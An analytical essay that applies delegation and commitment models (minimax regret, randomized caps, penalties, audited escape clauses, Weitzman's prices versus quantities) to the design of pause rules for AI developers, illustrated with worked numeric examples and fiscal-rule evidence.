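Payments make it possible to offer different terms to different people, but they create another problem. Galperti's *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (2015) studies a firm or government that offers commitment devices to people who differ in how inconsistent they are over time. If the provider could observe each person's inconsistency, it would give each of them a device with the right amount of flexibility.

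An earlier version, Galperti (2012), explains the problem that arises when the provider can't tell consistent people from inconsistent ones. Suppose a savings account for inconsistent people rewards deposits and charges for withdrawals. A consistent person expects to collect the rewards more often and pay the charges less often, so he wants the account too. To make it less attractive to him, the provider limits both deposits and withdrawals, which leaves inconsistent savers with less flexibility than they should have.

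The provider may also have to stop inconsistent savers from choosing the account designed for consistent ones. It can do this by adding the option of a very large withdrawal to that account. A consistent saver never uses the option, but an inconsistent saver who knows his own weakness avoids the account because he expects to give in and make the withdrawal.

A government that paid AI developers to commit to slower schedules would face the first of these problems, because developers that would have gone slowly anyway would sign up for the money. By Galperti's reasoning, the government might limit how far a subsidized developer could depart from its schedule, whether by speeding up or by slowing down further.

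## Rules for when the odds themselves are unknown

The caps and gaps above depend on the planner's odds. She caps the pace at 0.75 because she thinks every ideal pace between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and she offers two speeds because she thinks the evidence clusters. For AI, she may have no defensible odds. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a 2023 study of experts' and forecasters' views on extreme AI risk, in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100.

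### Worst-case payoff and minimax regret

A planner who doesn't know the odds can still compare rules by how badly each could turn out. She can pick the rule whose lowest possible payoff is highest. Or she can use minimax regret, which goes back to Savage (1951) and Milnor (1954). Regret is the difference between what she gets and what she could have got if she had known the facts. Under minimax regret, she picks the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest.

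Suppose going ahead with a model gains 40 if the model is safe and loses 30 if it is dangerous, while pausing gives 0 either way. A planner who maximizes the worst payoff pauses, because the worst payoff is 0 for pausing and −30 for going ahead. A planner who minimizes her largest regret goes ahead, because her regret is 30 if she goes ahead and the model is dangerous, but 40 if she pauses and the model is safe.

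### The best fixed rule is all or nothing

*Delegation without Priors*, a November 2026 paper by Wei He, Fei Li, Jiangtao Li and four co-authors, applies minimax regret to the pace problem. The planner knows that the ideal pace lies between 0 and 1 and that the developer wants to go faster than the ideal by b, but she doesn't know which ideal paces are likely. Her loss is again the square of the gap between the actual and ideal pace. Since she would lose nothing if she knew the ideal pace, her regret equals her loss, and both criteria recommend the same rule.

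If she can't use a lottery, the best guarantee comes from an extreme:

- If b is at most ½, she gives the developer full discretion, and her largest regret is b².
- If b is above ½, she fixes the pace at 0.5, and her largest regret is ¼.

A compromise doesn't improve the guarantee. If a rule permits a pace that some developer would freely choose, that developer will go exactly b faster than the ideal pace. A rule that varies the pace but permits none of these freely chosen paces does even worse.

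A cap can give the same guarantee as full discretion. At a bias of 0.25, a cap of 0.75 also has a largest regret of 0.0625, because it keeps the pace within 0.25 of the ideal. For any bias up to 0.5, the cap that is best under even odds has the same largest regret as full discretion. A planner who only half believes the odds are even can therefore impose that cap without increasing her largest regret.

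### How a lottery improves the guarantee

In the paper's simplest example, the bias is 0.5 and the best fixed rule has a maximum regret of 0.25. The planner instead randomizes. With probability ⅓ she fixes the pace at 0.25, and with probability ⅔ she lets the developer choose any pace from 0.5 to 1.

| Ideal pace | Loss at a fixed pace of 0.25 | Loss with free choice from 0.5 to 1 | Average loss under the lottery |
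|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The lottery hedges between the fixed pace, which does badly when the ideal pace is high, and free choice, which does badly when the ideal pace is low. No ideal pace makes both do badly, so the average loss never exceeds 0.1875.

This benefit exists only because the odds are unknown. As Jia points out, if the planner knew them, the expected loss from a lottery over caps would be an average of the losses from the individual caps, so it could never be lower than the loss from the best cap.

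### The best random rule

The best possible lottery always permits one default pace, a₀, and always forbids the paces just above it. Sometimes it also permits a range of faster paces, whose lower and upper limits vary from draw to draw. The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b)),

the gap extends from a₀ to at least 2b − a₀, and the largest regret is a₀².

| Bias | Largest regret, best fixed rule | Largest regret, best random rule | Default pace | Gap extends to at least |
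|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0594 | 0.244 | 0.256 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.1263 | 0.355 | 0.445 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 | 0.408 | 0.592 |
| 0.75 | 0.2500 | 0.2317 | 0.481 | 1.019 |

Randomizing helps most at a bias of 0.5, where it cuts the largest regret by a third, compared with only 5 percent at a bias of 0.25.

The gap keeps developers who are near danger at the default pace. When the ideal pace is 0, the developer wants pace b, which is faster than the default, so it would take any permitted pace slightly above the default. The gap removes every pace that is closer to b than the default is. Unlike the two-speed rule, this works even if the evidence doesn't cluster.

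Randomness also helps the planner separate developers with different evidence. She wants developers with better evidence to go faster on average, though not as fast as they would like. But this gives developers near danger a reason to act as if their evidence were better. The planner can discourage them by making the pace more variable for developers that choose to go faster, since with squared losses both sides dislike an unpredictable pace. The variance works like money burning, because it hurts everyone but makes the faster options less tempting.

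At a bias of 0.5, a developer with an ideal pace of 0 gets the default of 0.408 for certain. A developer with an ideal pace of 0.5 gets 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Developers with higher ideal paces get the same average and variance, because responding further to their evidence would require too much extra variance.

*Delegation without Priors* proves that no rule does better by constructing the least favourable odds. At a bias of 0.5, these are an 18 percent chance of an ideal pace of 0, a 30 percent chance of 1, and the rest spread between 0 and 0.5. For any point x in that range, the ideal paces above x average x + 0.5, which is the pace that a developer with an ideal of x wants. The planner therefore gains nothing by moving a cap within the range. Against these odds every rule loses at least a₀² on average, so no rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

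The planner can also run the lottery in stages. She first draws and announces the lower limit of the faster range. The developer then either keeps to the default or applies for the faster range, and a second draw determines whether the application succeeds. In the paper's construction, a little over half of applications succeed when the bias is 0.5, however good the developer's evidence is.

### When the planner knows the average

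A planner who doesn't know how likely each ideal pace is may still trust an estimate of the average ideal pace. Jia shows that in this case a randomly drawn cap gives a better guarantee than any fixed cap, and that no other rule improves on it as long as the average exceeds the bias. The planner tells the developer the cap before the developer chooses a pace.

Suppose the average ideal pace is 0.5 and the bias is 0.25. The best lottery sets the cap at 1 half the time, at 0.5 about 7 percent of the time, and somewhere in between the rest of the time. The planner's expected loss under the least favourable odds with that average is 0.054, compared with 0.0625 for the best fixed cap.

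Each fixed cap has its own worst case. A cap of 1 loses 0.0625 if the ideal pace is always 0.5. A cap of 0.5 loses nothing in that case, but it loses 0.156 on average if the ideal pace is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A planner who announces a fixed cap risks facing the odds under which it loses most, while the lottery spreads that risk.

The gap disappears because the average ideal pace is known. If some ideal paces lie below the average, others must lie above it, where the random cap loses less. Without a known average, the ideal pace might always be close to 0, and the planner needs the default and the gap to protect against that. Jia also solves that problem, by a different method, and gets the same largest regret of a₀².

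Hu and Li proved in a 2023 working paper that a planner who knows the average ideal pace but can't set limits at random does best to permit a single range of paces. Jia calculates that with a bias of 0.25 and an average ideal pace of 0.8, the best fixed cap is 0.9, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.040. Full discretion would lose 0.0625, and the best random cap guarantees a loss of at most 0.034. Knowing only the average can therefore be enough to make a partial limit better than full discretion, though at an average of 0.5 no fixed cap has a better guarantee than full discretion.

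### When the planner doesn't know the developer's preferences

The planner is unlikely to know the developer's exact bias either. If she knows only an upper limit, *Delegation without Priors* shows that she should use the rule for that limit, because a developer with a weaker bias never leaves her worse off under the same rule. A planner who could assign odds to the bias would be less cautious and set a cap between those for the weaker and stronger biases.

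The bias may also depend on the evidence. A developer might nearly agree with the planner when danger is close but want to go much faster than she does when the evidence is favorable. Suppose the bias is 0.1 at an ideal pace of 0 and rises steadily to 0.6 at an ideal pace of 1. Full discretion could lose 0.36, while a fixed cap of 0.7 never loses more than 0.09. The best rule is again a random cap, with a largest expected loss of 0.071. The cap is 0.6 a third of the time, 1 a third of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere in between, so the developer can always choose freely up to 0.6.

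A gap also requires the planner to know how the developer would choose between its two ends. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu study a planner unsure of both the facts and the decision-maker's preferences. They find that for broad classes of such uncertainty, the best permitted set has no gaps, so when the choice is a single number, such as a pace, the set is one unbroken range.

AI companies often have separate triggers for different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A planner could link them, so that a developer that moves slowly in one area can move faster in another. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, show that linking doesn't improve the guarantee if the planner knows nothing about the odds of each danger or how the dangers are related. Their proof assumes that losses from different decisions add up and that the conflict of interest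 has a similar form in each. Linking can help when the odds are known, because the planner can allow more freedom in one area in exchange for restraint in another.

### Speed limits while society is still learning

In these models the developer already has its evidence and makes one choice. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo let information arrive over time, both from scaling up a technology and from waiting. Their regulator assigns odds to the technology being harmful, but she doesn't know what else the firm might learn or how much more risk it would accept than she would.

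They prove that the best guarantee again comes from a cap at the level she would choose herself, now updated each period as she learns. They call this an adaptive speed limit.

The earlier technology has a 60 percent chance of being harmless, in which case full use gains 10 a year, and a 40 percent chance of doing 30 of harm a year. Suppose a year at a tenth of full scale would reveal which it is, and nobody can reverse adoption. The regulator would run the trial, which loses 0.6 on average in the first year. She would then go to full scale if the technology proved harmless and stay at a tenth if it didn't, for an average gain of 4.8 in the second year. Her speed limit is therefore a tenth of full scale in the first year and depends on the trial's result after that.

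A firm that counted only 10 percent of the harm would rather go straight to full scale, which it would value at 9.6 over the two years, compared with about 6.4 for running the trial first. The limit requires it to wait for the trial's result. If the firm's own laboratory finds before the trial that the technology is harmful, the firm will not start at all, which also benefits the regulator.

She can't guarantee herself more than this, because the firm may learn nothing she doesn't know. In that case, no rule does better than making the decision herself. Choosing the limit at random wouldn't raise the guarantee either.

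The regulator also doesn't have to commit to the speed limit in advance. Other rules can fail because the firm stops early or pushes ahead to influence the next rule. They can also fail because the regulator learns enough to rule out the cases that justified a provision, or no longer wants to enforce it once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. The same holds if waiting also gives society time to make the technology safer.

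### Could a pause trigger be drawn by lot?

A lottery needs much stronger commitment than a speed limit, because its guarantee holds only before the draw. In the example with a bias of 0.5, the largest regret before the draw is 0.1875. If the draw then fixes the pace at 0.25, the largest regret rises to 0.5625, more than twice what it is under the best fixed rule. The planner would then want to draw again, and so would a developer that wanted to go faster. The planner would therefore need a public draw that nobody could rig and a law against repeating it.

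Jia says that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but that banks have extended credit lines at random in large field experiments. Jia suggests a public lottery over approval ceilings, and says that assigning different limits to comparable loans or projects has the same effect. A bank with thousands of borrowers can average out good and bad draws, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would harm everyone. If five developers each had a ⅓ chance of drawing the slow pace, the chance that all five drew it would be 1 in 243.

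The staged version resembles an ordinary approval process, but the regulator would have to reject nearly half of the applications from developers with excellent evidence, solely because of a random draw. At a bias of 0.25, this would improve the guarantee by 5 percent.

In the earlier stopping problem, each unit of progress gains 1 and crossing the danger level loses 0.9. Regret is measured against a planner who knows the danger level and stops just short of it. Without odds for where that level lies, never starting has a largest regret of 1, and every fixed trigger from 0.1 upwards has a largest regret of 0.9. The best lottery reduces the largest regret to 0.60 by forbidding the project a third of the time and otherwise drawing a random capability trigger between 0 and 1.

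If the danger level is in fact equally likely to be anywhere, this lottery crosses it 40 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the biased developer with no limit. The lottery's risk is so high because lost progress counts as almost as regrettable as a catastrophe. If the damage from a catastrophe is 9 instead of 0.9, the best lottery forbids the project 89 percent of the time and reduces the largest regret only from 1 to 0.95. Randomizing therefore achieves little when the possible damage is much larger than the possible gain, which is when a pause rule matters most.

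### Does worst-case reasoning suit catastrophic stakes?

The result that full discretion is best up to a bias of ½ shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because it assumes squared loss, which treats going too slowly as just as bad as going too fast. If going too fast counts k times as heavily, then by the same argument discretion is the best fixed rule only up to a bias of 1/(1 + √k). Above that bias, the planner fixes the pace at the same value, which is 0.25 at k = 9 and 0.09 at k = 100. A planner worried about catastrophe will therefore fix a slow pace even for a developer with a fairly weak bias.

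Looking only at the worst payoff has the opposite drawback of being too cautious. In the example where going ahead gains 40 or loses 30, raising the gain to a million wouldn't change the decision to pause. The decision depends on which outcomes the planner counts as possible, and a pause may also end terribly if a careless rival takes the lead. A planner can't guarantee anything without ruling out some possibilities. In Gan's model, for example, a regulator can promise both low risk and a limited delay only if she can rule out very unproductive safety research.

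Regret takes the lost gain into account, but the choice it recommends can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the planner in that example could also shut down existing AI systems, which would lose 100 if the new model was safe and gain 20 if it was dangerous. The largest regret from going ahead rises from 30 to 50, because she could have gained 20 where she lost 30. The largest regret from pausing stays at 40, so she now pauses. She would not choose the shutdown, because its largest regret is 140. Developers and regulators could therefore argue for the result they want by adding options.

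Worst-case reasoning is easier to defend when the worst case is plausible. Koh and Sanguanmoo work out which pattern of learning by a firm makes a rule without a hard limit, such as a steady tax on progress, perform worst. At first the firm learns nothing. Later, bad news would make it stop, but none arrives, and the lack of it keeps the firm just confident enough to continue. A technology whose harms are rare and enormous could easily produce this pattern, since years without a disaster would make the firm more optimistic even if the danger still lay ahead.

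## Penalties, escape clauses and outside verification

The rules so far have been unbreakable, so nobody could spend from a locked account or exceed a cap. A real planner can only penalize a breach, and only up to a limit. She may also want to allow exceptions for emergencies, but then someone has to decide what counts as an emergency.

### When developers can break the limit

Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study a government that can borrow as much as it likes. Society announces in advance a penalty for each level of borrowing, up to some maximum. The penalty hurts society as well as the government, as a higher interest rate on the national debt would. A government whose need to spend is θ maximizes

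θU + βδ(V − P),

where U is the value of spending now, V is the value of the future that its borrowing leaves, and P is the penalty. Society values the same choice at θU + δ(V − P).

Halac and Yared prove that the penalty for a breach should be either zero or the maximum, rather than growing with the size of the breach. Their proof uses the planner's net gain from letting a type consume slightly more, which was 1 − G(θ) in the savings problem. Suppose a sliding scale leads governments with slightly different needs to borrow slightly different amounts. Where 1 − G falls as needs rise, society would do better to make their borrowing more alike. Where 1 − G rises, society would do better to rule out the middle of the range, so that governments move to one end or the other. The proof assumes that nobody borrows the least or the most possible, so it doesn't cover Ambrus and Egorov's examples of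 partial waste, in which some people save nothing.

The best rule is then a borrowing limit with the maximum penalty for exceeding it, provided that, as need increases, 1 − G falls and then rises, only falls, or only rises. Uniform, exponential and lognormal distributions meet this condition. Governments with low needs borrow what they like, and those with higher needs borrow up to the limit. Those with the highest needs may exceed it and accept the penalty.

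The pace example can include such a penalty. The ideal pace is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer wants to go 0.25 faster than the ideal. A developer that breaks its cap faces a penalty that harms the planner just as much as the developer. Shutting down a useful AI service would be a penalty of this kind, since customers lose it too.

With a cap of 0.75, the developer whose ideal pace is 1 wants 1.25. Staying at the cap, 0.5 below that, lowers its payoff by 0.5² = 0.25, so it respects the cap only if the penalty is at least 0.25.

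| Maximum penalty | Tightest cap that everyone respects | Loss with that cap | Developers that would break a cap of 0.75 | Loss with a cap of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0% | 0.0417 |
| 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.0438 | 10% | 0.0598 |
| 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0490 | 20% | 0.0670 |
| 0.04 | 1.05 | 0.0552 | 30% | 0.0672 |

With a penalty of 0.09, a cap of 0.75 leads to a larger loss than the 0.0625 from having no cap. A fifth of developers still go as fast as they like, and punishing them adds to the planner's loss. She should loosen the cap to 0.95, which nobody breaks. A planner who copies the ideal cap from a model with perfect enforcement can therefore do worse than one who sets no cap.

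### Why the best rule may allow some breaches

When the ideal pace is evenly spread, developers often have a strong case for going fast, so punishing them does a lot of harm. Suppose instead that the density of ideal paces is highest at 0 and falls steadily to zero at 1. A planner with unlimited penalties would then set the cap at 0.5. With weaker penalties, her best choice is a looser cap that a few developers still break.

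| Maximum penalty | Best cap | Developers that break it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5625 or more | 0.50 | 0% | 0.0449 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.7% | 0.0503 |
| 0.09 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 0.0573 |
| 0.04 | 0.87 | 3.4% | 0.0601 |

With a penalty of 0.09, she could still choose the cap of 0.95 that everyone respects, but she would lose 0.0594. Loosening the cap that far to get the last 2 percent of developers to comply would let many of the others go too fast.

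Halac and Yared give the exact condition under which society should set a limit so tight that the highest types will break it. The comparison begins with the tightest limit that even the highest type would respect, and the lowest type bound by that limit. Society should set a tighter limit if and only if the average of 1 − G from that lowest type to the highest type is below the value of 1 − G at the highest type. This requires penalties to be weak and extreme needs to be rare. If penalties are strong, society can deter everyone from breaking a tight limit, and if extreme needs are common, it would have to punish too often.

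Harsher penalties allow a tighter limit with fewer breaches, as the table shows, so a regulator that gains new enforcement powers should also tighten its limit. If high needs become more likely, the limit should usually be looser, because the losses from punishing breaches would otherwise be too large.

When uncertainty grows and more extreme needs become possible, society has to loosen the limit if it wants nobody to break it. If society already accepts breaches, Halac and Yared find that it should tighten the limit instead, because the new extreme cases are rare and will break the limit anyway.

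Under this kind of pause rule, a developer with an overwhelming reason to continue can break the pause and accept the largest penalty the law allows, without anyone having to lift it first. Its willingness to accept the penalty is the evidence that its reason is strong, so it doesn't have to prove anything. But a reckless developer, or one that expects a fortune from winning a race, would accept the penalty too.

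The penalty also comes after the breach. A country can recover from a year of overspending, but a developer that breaks a pause may cross the danger level. Penalties alone are therefore better suited to a cap well below the danger level than to the last trigger before it.

The all-or-nothing result depends on the penalty being wasteful. Halac and Yared note that intermediate penalties could produce the ideal outcome if they hurt only the government and society had a wide enough range of them. In the pace example, a fee of 0.5 per unit of pace, paid to the public, would make a developer with a bias of 0.25 go at the ideal pace. A regulator that can collect fines should therefore use a sliding scale, at least for harms the developer can afford to pay for.

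### When only successors can punish

When there is no outside enforcer, a decision-maker who breaks a rule has to fear only what later decision-makers will do. Halac and Yared (2025), in *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, work out the best arrangement for a series of governments, each of which overvalues its own spending but agrees with society about the other governments' spending.

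Governments begin in a responsible phase with a borrowing limit. If a government breaks the limit, the country enters an irresponsible phase in which governments borrow even more than their own bias would lead them to. The phase ends when a government borrows enough, typically because a crisis creates a great need to spend. Today's government wants to avoid this phase because it doesn't benefit from its successors' overspending.

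The punishment must itself be credible. Let P be the size of the punishment that everyone expects from future governments. That expectation affects how far today's government will overspend to punish its predecessor, and so supports a punishment of some size T(P) today. The arrangement lasts only if T(P) = P. P = 0 always meets this condition, because nobody punishes today if nobody expects punishment tomorrow. In an example with logarithmic utility, a positive solution exists only if governments are patient enough and biased enough. Governments with little bias stay close to the best policy, so they won't overspend by enough to deter anyone.

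Halac and Yared simulate the arrangement with a bias equivalent to β = 0.87 and δ = 0.943. They chose these values so that governments free to set their own spending would match the average and variability of US public spending from 1970 to 2020. With these values, the country moves back and forth between the two phases.

Governments have set precedents of this sort with fiscal rules. After Chile's government broke its rule in 2009, the next administration continued to ignore it. Halac and Yared (2014) mention that France and Germany informally abandoned their fiscal rules in 2003.

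A voluntary AI pause would be hard to sustain by threatening a period of reckless development if someone breaks it, because that development could itself cause the catastrophe. The threat also wouldn't deter a developer that disregards harm to others. Using a loose future cap as a deterrent has the same problem when evidence persists. A pause therefore needs penalties other than more AI progress.

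### An escape clause with an audit

Instead of punishing developers that go too fast, the planner can check their reasons first. In Halac and Yared (2020), *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, the planner can learn exactly what the decision-maker knows, at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The decision-maker may choose anything below the limit. If the limit constrains him badly enough, he can request an audit, and the planner then allows what she would have chosen herself.

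Suppose that in the pace example the ideal pace is evenly spread, the bias is 0.25, and an audit costs the planner k. If k is below 0.0625, her best rule of this type sets the cap at √k and audits developers whose ideal pace is above 2√k.

| Cost of an audit | Cap without an audit | Developers audited | Loss, including audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.0087 |
| 0.0225 | 0.15 | 70% | 0.0180 |
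| 0.04 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.0293 |
| Above 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0% | 0.0417 |

The escape clause excludes developers that the cap constrains only slightly. If an audit costs 0.04, the cap is 0.2. The planner loses only 0.01 by holding a developer with an ideal pace of 0.3 to that cap, so an audit isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile at an ideal pace of 0.4, where she would lose 0.04 by keeping the cap.

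The dividing line of 0.0625 is the harm done by a developer that goes 0.25 too fast. Below that line, an audit costs less than the harm from trusting the developer. Once audits are worth using, the cap falls from 0.75 to 0.25 or less, because developers with good reasons to go faster can use an audit to exceed it. An escape clause is therefore a reason to set a stricter cap. With cheap audits, the rule becomes close to a licensing system, in which most developers need approval for anything beyond slow progress.

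The person who lifts an AI pause should gain nothing from the project continuing. The evidence for lifting it should be whatever would change the planner's own decision, such as proof that the safeguards work. News that a rival is close behind wouldn't count unless it also changed the danger. A developer that asks for an audit and doesn't qualify to resume should pay for the audit, since otherwise it loses nothing by asking.

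Unlike a penalty, an audit happens before the developer goes ahead, which matters a great deal if the harm is irreversible. But in the model, the auditor always finds the truth. AI evaluators can miss a capability, and some relevant facts, such as how an AI system will behave when millions of people use it, may not exist at the time of the audit.

### When auditing only the middle is better

An earlier version of Halac and Yared's paper shows that when audit costs are higher, the planner may instead want to audit only requests for intermediate actions and leave low and high ones unaudited.

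Suppose the ideal pace is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.85, each equally likely, and the bias is 0.2. A developer whose ideal pace is 0.2 wants to go at 0.4, so it would claim 0.4 if it could. It would never claim 0.85, which is far too fast for it. The planner can therefore allow 0.2 and 0.85 without an audit and check only requests for 0.4. Every developer then goes at its ideal pace, and the planner pays for half as many audits as she would if she checked every request above 0.2.

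Now suppose 5 percent of developers have an ideal pace of 0.65, with the rest still evenly divided. These developers want 0.85, which is 0.2 too fast, and take it without an audit. If an audit costs less than about 0.005, the planner should audit the fast requests too, which restores the ordinary escape clause. If it costs between 0.005 and about 0.02, she should audit only the middle requests and accept that these developers will go too fast. If it costs more than that, she should not use audits at all.

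An AI regulator would have trouble defending a rule that scrutinized moderate plans but approved the most ambitious ones without question. The rule works only if developers near danger are afraid to use the fast option, but reckless developers wouldn't be. The planner must also be able to commit to decisions she will later find inefficient. Halac and Yared show that if she can't, a limit with an escape clause is always the best rule.

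### Overriding a cautious guardian at a price

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can still override the banker, but it incurs a penalty if it does. In ordinary times the banker sets policy independently. When a large shock hits, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overridden. Lohmann shows that the best penalty is above zero but finite, because the government wants commitment in ordinary times but flexibility after large shocks.

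A version of the pace example works similarly. A safety board knows the evidence but always prefers a pace of 0. A minister shares the developer's bias of 0.25 and can overrule the board, but doing so carries a political penalty of 0.0625. He accepts a pace up to 0.25 below the one he wants, because his loss from that gap is at most 0.25² = 0.0625. The board therefore allows a pace 0.25 below his preference. That pace is the planner's ideal, and the minister never overrules the board.

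This depends on setting the right penalty for overruling the board. If there is no penalty, the minister gets what he wants and the planner loses 0.0625. If the penalty is 0.16, the board holds most developers 0.15 below their ideal pace, and the planner loses about 0.020. If the minister can't overrule the board at all, the pace is always 0 and the planner loses 0.333.

In an AI pause, the board could be a safety regulator and the minister an elected official with the power to end the pause. The burden of overriding the board has to fall on the official personally. He might have to justify the decision in public, for instance, or win a vote in the legislature. A payment from the national budget wouldn't deter him much. The board also has to understand the evidence, or it would give way in the wrong cases. Because the board yields to pressure, a lack of overrides wouldn't prove that it was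 independent.

### How strict a commitment savers choose

In a savings experiment by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, the restricted account had a 10 percent penalty for early withdrawal, a 20 percent penalty, or a ban on early withdrawal. The strictest version attracted the most money. Strictness made less difference to deposits when the restricted account paid more interest than the unrestricted one. This suggests that some participants had no present bias or didn't foresee it, and chose the restricted account for the interest.

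If people who foresee their own bias choose strict terms, a company that insists on an easy exit from its pause rule may not expect to need restraining. But the participants accepted strict terms for only part of their money and could leave as much as they liked in the freely accessible account, so the result doesn't show that they would have locked up everything.

In the retirement model by Beshears and colleagues, an intermediate penalty can work badly when people's biases vary. The most biased people pay it most often, so they lose the most even if everyone shares the proceeds. A moderate fine for breaking an AI pause could similarly restrain only the careful developers, while the most biased ones pay it and continue.

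### How often governments keep their rules

Governments have much more experience than AI developers with limits that can be broken. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts compliance with fiscal rules at around 60 percent over the past two decades, according to a July 2026 commentary by the bank Northern Trust, published by Advisor Perspectives. Halac and Yared (2022) cite the IMF for a figure of about 50 percent. The figures cover different periods, but both show that governments often break their fiscal rules.

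Halac and Yared report that breaches are more common where legal and political institutions are weak, where limits are strict, and after bad economic shocks. Their model predicts all three patterns. A breach during a crisis doesn't by itself show that a rule has failed, because the best rule may allow for it. But breaches 40 or 50 percent of the time are hard to reconcile with a model that justifies them only in rare, extreme conditions. Many of the limits are probably too strict for the penalties that enforce them.

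Those penalties are often weak. In 2015, 89 countries had limits on debt or deficits, but only 55 had a formal enforcement procedure. Northern Trust counts six eurozone countries currently subject to the European Union's excessive deficit procedure, but notes that the EU has never imposed meaningful penalties. Lenders also punish breaches. EU countries that break the rules pay on average 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more interest than those that comply, though some of the gap may reflect other weaknesses in their finances.

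Governments also escape the rules without openly breaking them, by suspending limits, postponing targets, changing accounting methods or moving debts to bodies outside the budget. More than two thirds of countries have revised their rules since the COVID-19 pandemic, and the IMF found no improvement in compliance. Oxford Economics, a consultancy cited by Northern Trust, estimates that budget balances excluding interest payments improve by 1.1 percent of GDP in the three years before a country adopts a rule and worsen by the same amount in the two years after. A regulator who judged an AI pause rule by developers' behaviour just before it took effect could similarly overestimate how well the rule works.

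Halac and Yared cite evidence that the rules still discourage borrowing and prevent very large deficits when governments respect them. Switzerland's rule limits spending to what revenue would be in an average year. Halac and Yared treat it as an example of a rule with an escape clause, under which the government can exceed the limit in an emergency but must take costly measures later to make up for it.

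### Will developers abuse any escape clause?

Critics of escape clauses can point to this record to argue that anyone who wants to break a rule will always find an emergency to justify it. An AI developer will have plenty to choose from, such as a rival's progress, a promising medical use or a threat to national security. Some companies' rules already let them relax their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones.

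The objection holds for escape clauses that let the decision-maker decide whether they apply. Such a clause leaves developers completely free, since any developer can claim a good reason to use it. Many escape clauses in fiscal rules work this way, because the government that wants to spend more can often suspend the limit itself.

With an audited escape clause, a developer gains nothing from a false claim that the auditor catches. The clause is worth having if an audit costs less than the harm it prevents and a false claim is likely enough to fail. A penalty for failed requests can make up for some audit errors. Suppose an audit costs 0.01, so the cap is 0.1 and only developers with an ideal pace above 0.2 qualify. A developer whose ideal pace is just below 0.2 wants to go at 0.45, so it loses 0.35² ≈ 0.12 under the cap. If the auditor wrongly approves one false claim in ten, a penalty of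 about 0.014 for a failed request is enough to deter this developer from making a false claim. If the auditor wrongly approves half, the penalty has to be about 0.12.

A regulator that can't impose a penalty of that size should improve its audits before it offers an escape clause. Until then, it does better with a looser cap and no exceptions than with a strict cap that developers can persuade it to waive. But if a looser cap would let a developer reach the danger level, the regulator may have to keep the cap strict and accept that it will sometimes stop a safe project.

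## Tying the trigger to compute, capability or estimated risk

Penalties and audits both depend on a measurement, so the planner has to choose what to measure. A pause rule can limit an input such as the computing power (compute) a developer uses, an intermediate measure such as a model's test scores, or an outcome such as the estimated hazard.

Each trigger limits one quantity and lets others vary. A fixed amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve, so under a compute limit both capability and risk can rise. Under a capability limit, risk still depends on the safeguards around the model. Under a risk limit, the pace of development depends on how well safety work goes, so nobody can predict when a developer will reach a given capability.

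Some proposals combine these measures. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes thresholds for the activities in automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives to move resources to other uses, such as serving customers with existing AI.

### Prices and quantities

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) studies a simpler version of the choice. A regulator can order a quantity, or she can set a price and let the producer choose the quantity. If she knew all the costs and benefits, both methods would give the same result. When she is unsure, an order fixes the quantity but not its cost, while a price fixes the cost of the last unit but not the quantity. Neither gives the ideal result once the facts are known, so she has to judge which comes closer.

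Let b be the rate at which the benefit of an extra unit falls as the quantity grows, and c the rate at which its cost rises. Let σ² be the variance of her error about that cost. To a close approximation, the advantage of a price over an order is

σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

The order is better whenever b is larger than c.

For example, suppose a developer must decide how many months to test a model before release. At ten months, one more month is worth 10 to the public and costs the developer either 8 or 12, with equal probability. The cost of a further month rises by 1 with each month of testing. The regulator can order ten months of testing or charge 10 for each month skipped. Under the charge, the developer tests for 12 months if its costs are low and 8 if they are high.

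- If the value of a further month falls by only 0.5 with each month, the charge is better by 1, because the developer tests less when testing is expensive.
- If it falls by 3, the order is better by 4, because stopping at eight months gives up too much protection.

Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for planes might be efficient, but too few planes would be disastrous, so the organizers should order the number they need.

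A danger level creates a similar case for a hard limit over a fee if experts know roughly where it lies, and the case gets stronger as their knowledge improves. In the earlier stopping example, crossing the danger level causes a loss of 0.9. If that level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each unit of planned progress adds the same expected loss of 0.9, and a fee could work well. If the range is instead 0.4 to 0.6, the expected loss per unit jumps from 0 to 4.5 at 0.4, and a fee that is slightly too low could be disastrous.

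A limit may still be better when the danger level is very uncertain, because a developer loses most by delaying its most capable model, which may also be its most dangerous. Suppose that in the testing example another month of testing is worth 12 when it costs 12, and 8 when it costs 8. Even if its value falls by only 0.5 with each month, the order is now better by 3, because the charge leads the developer to test less in the more dangerous case.

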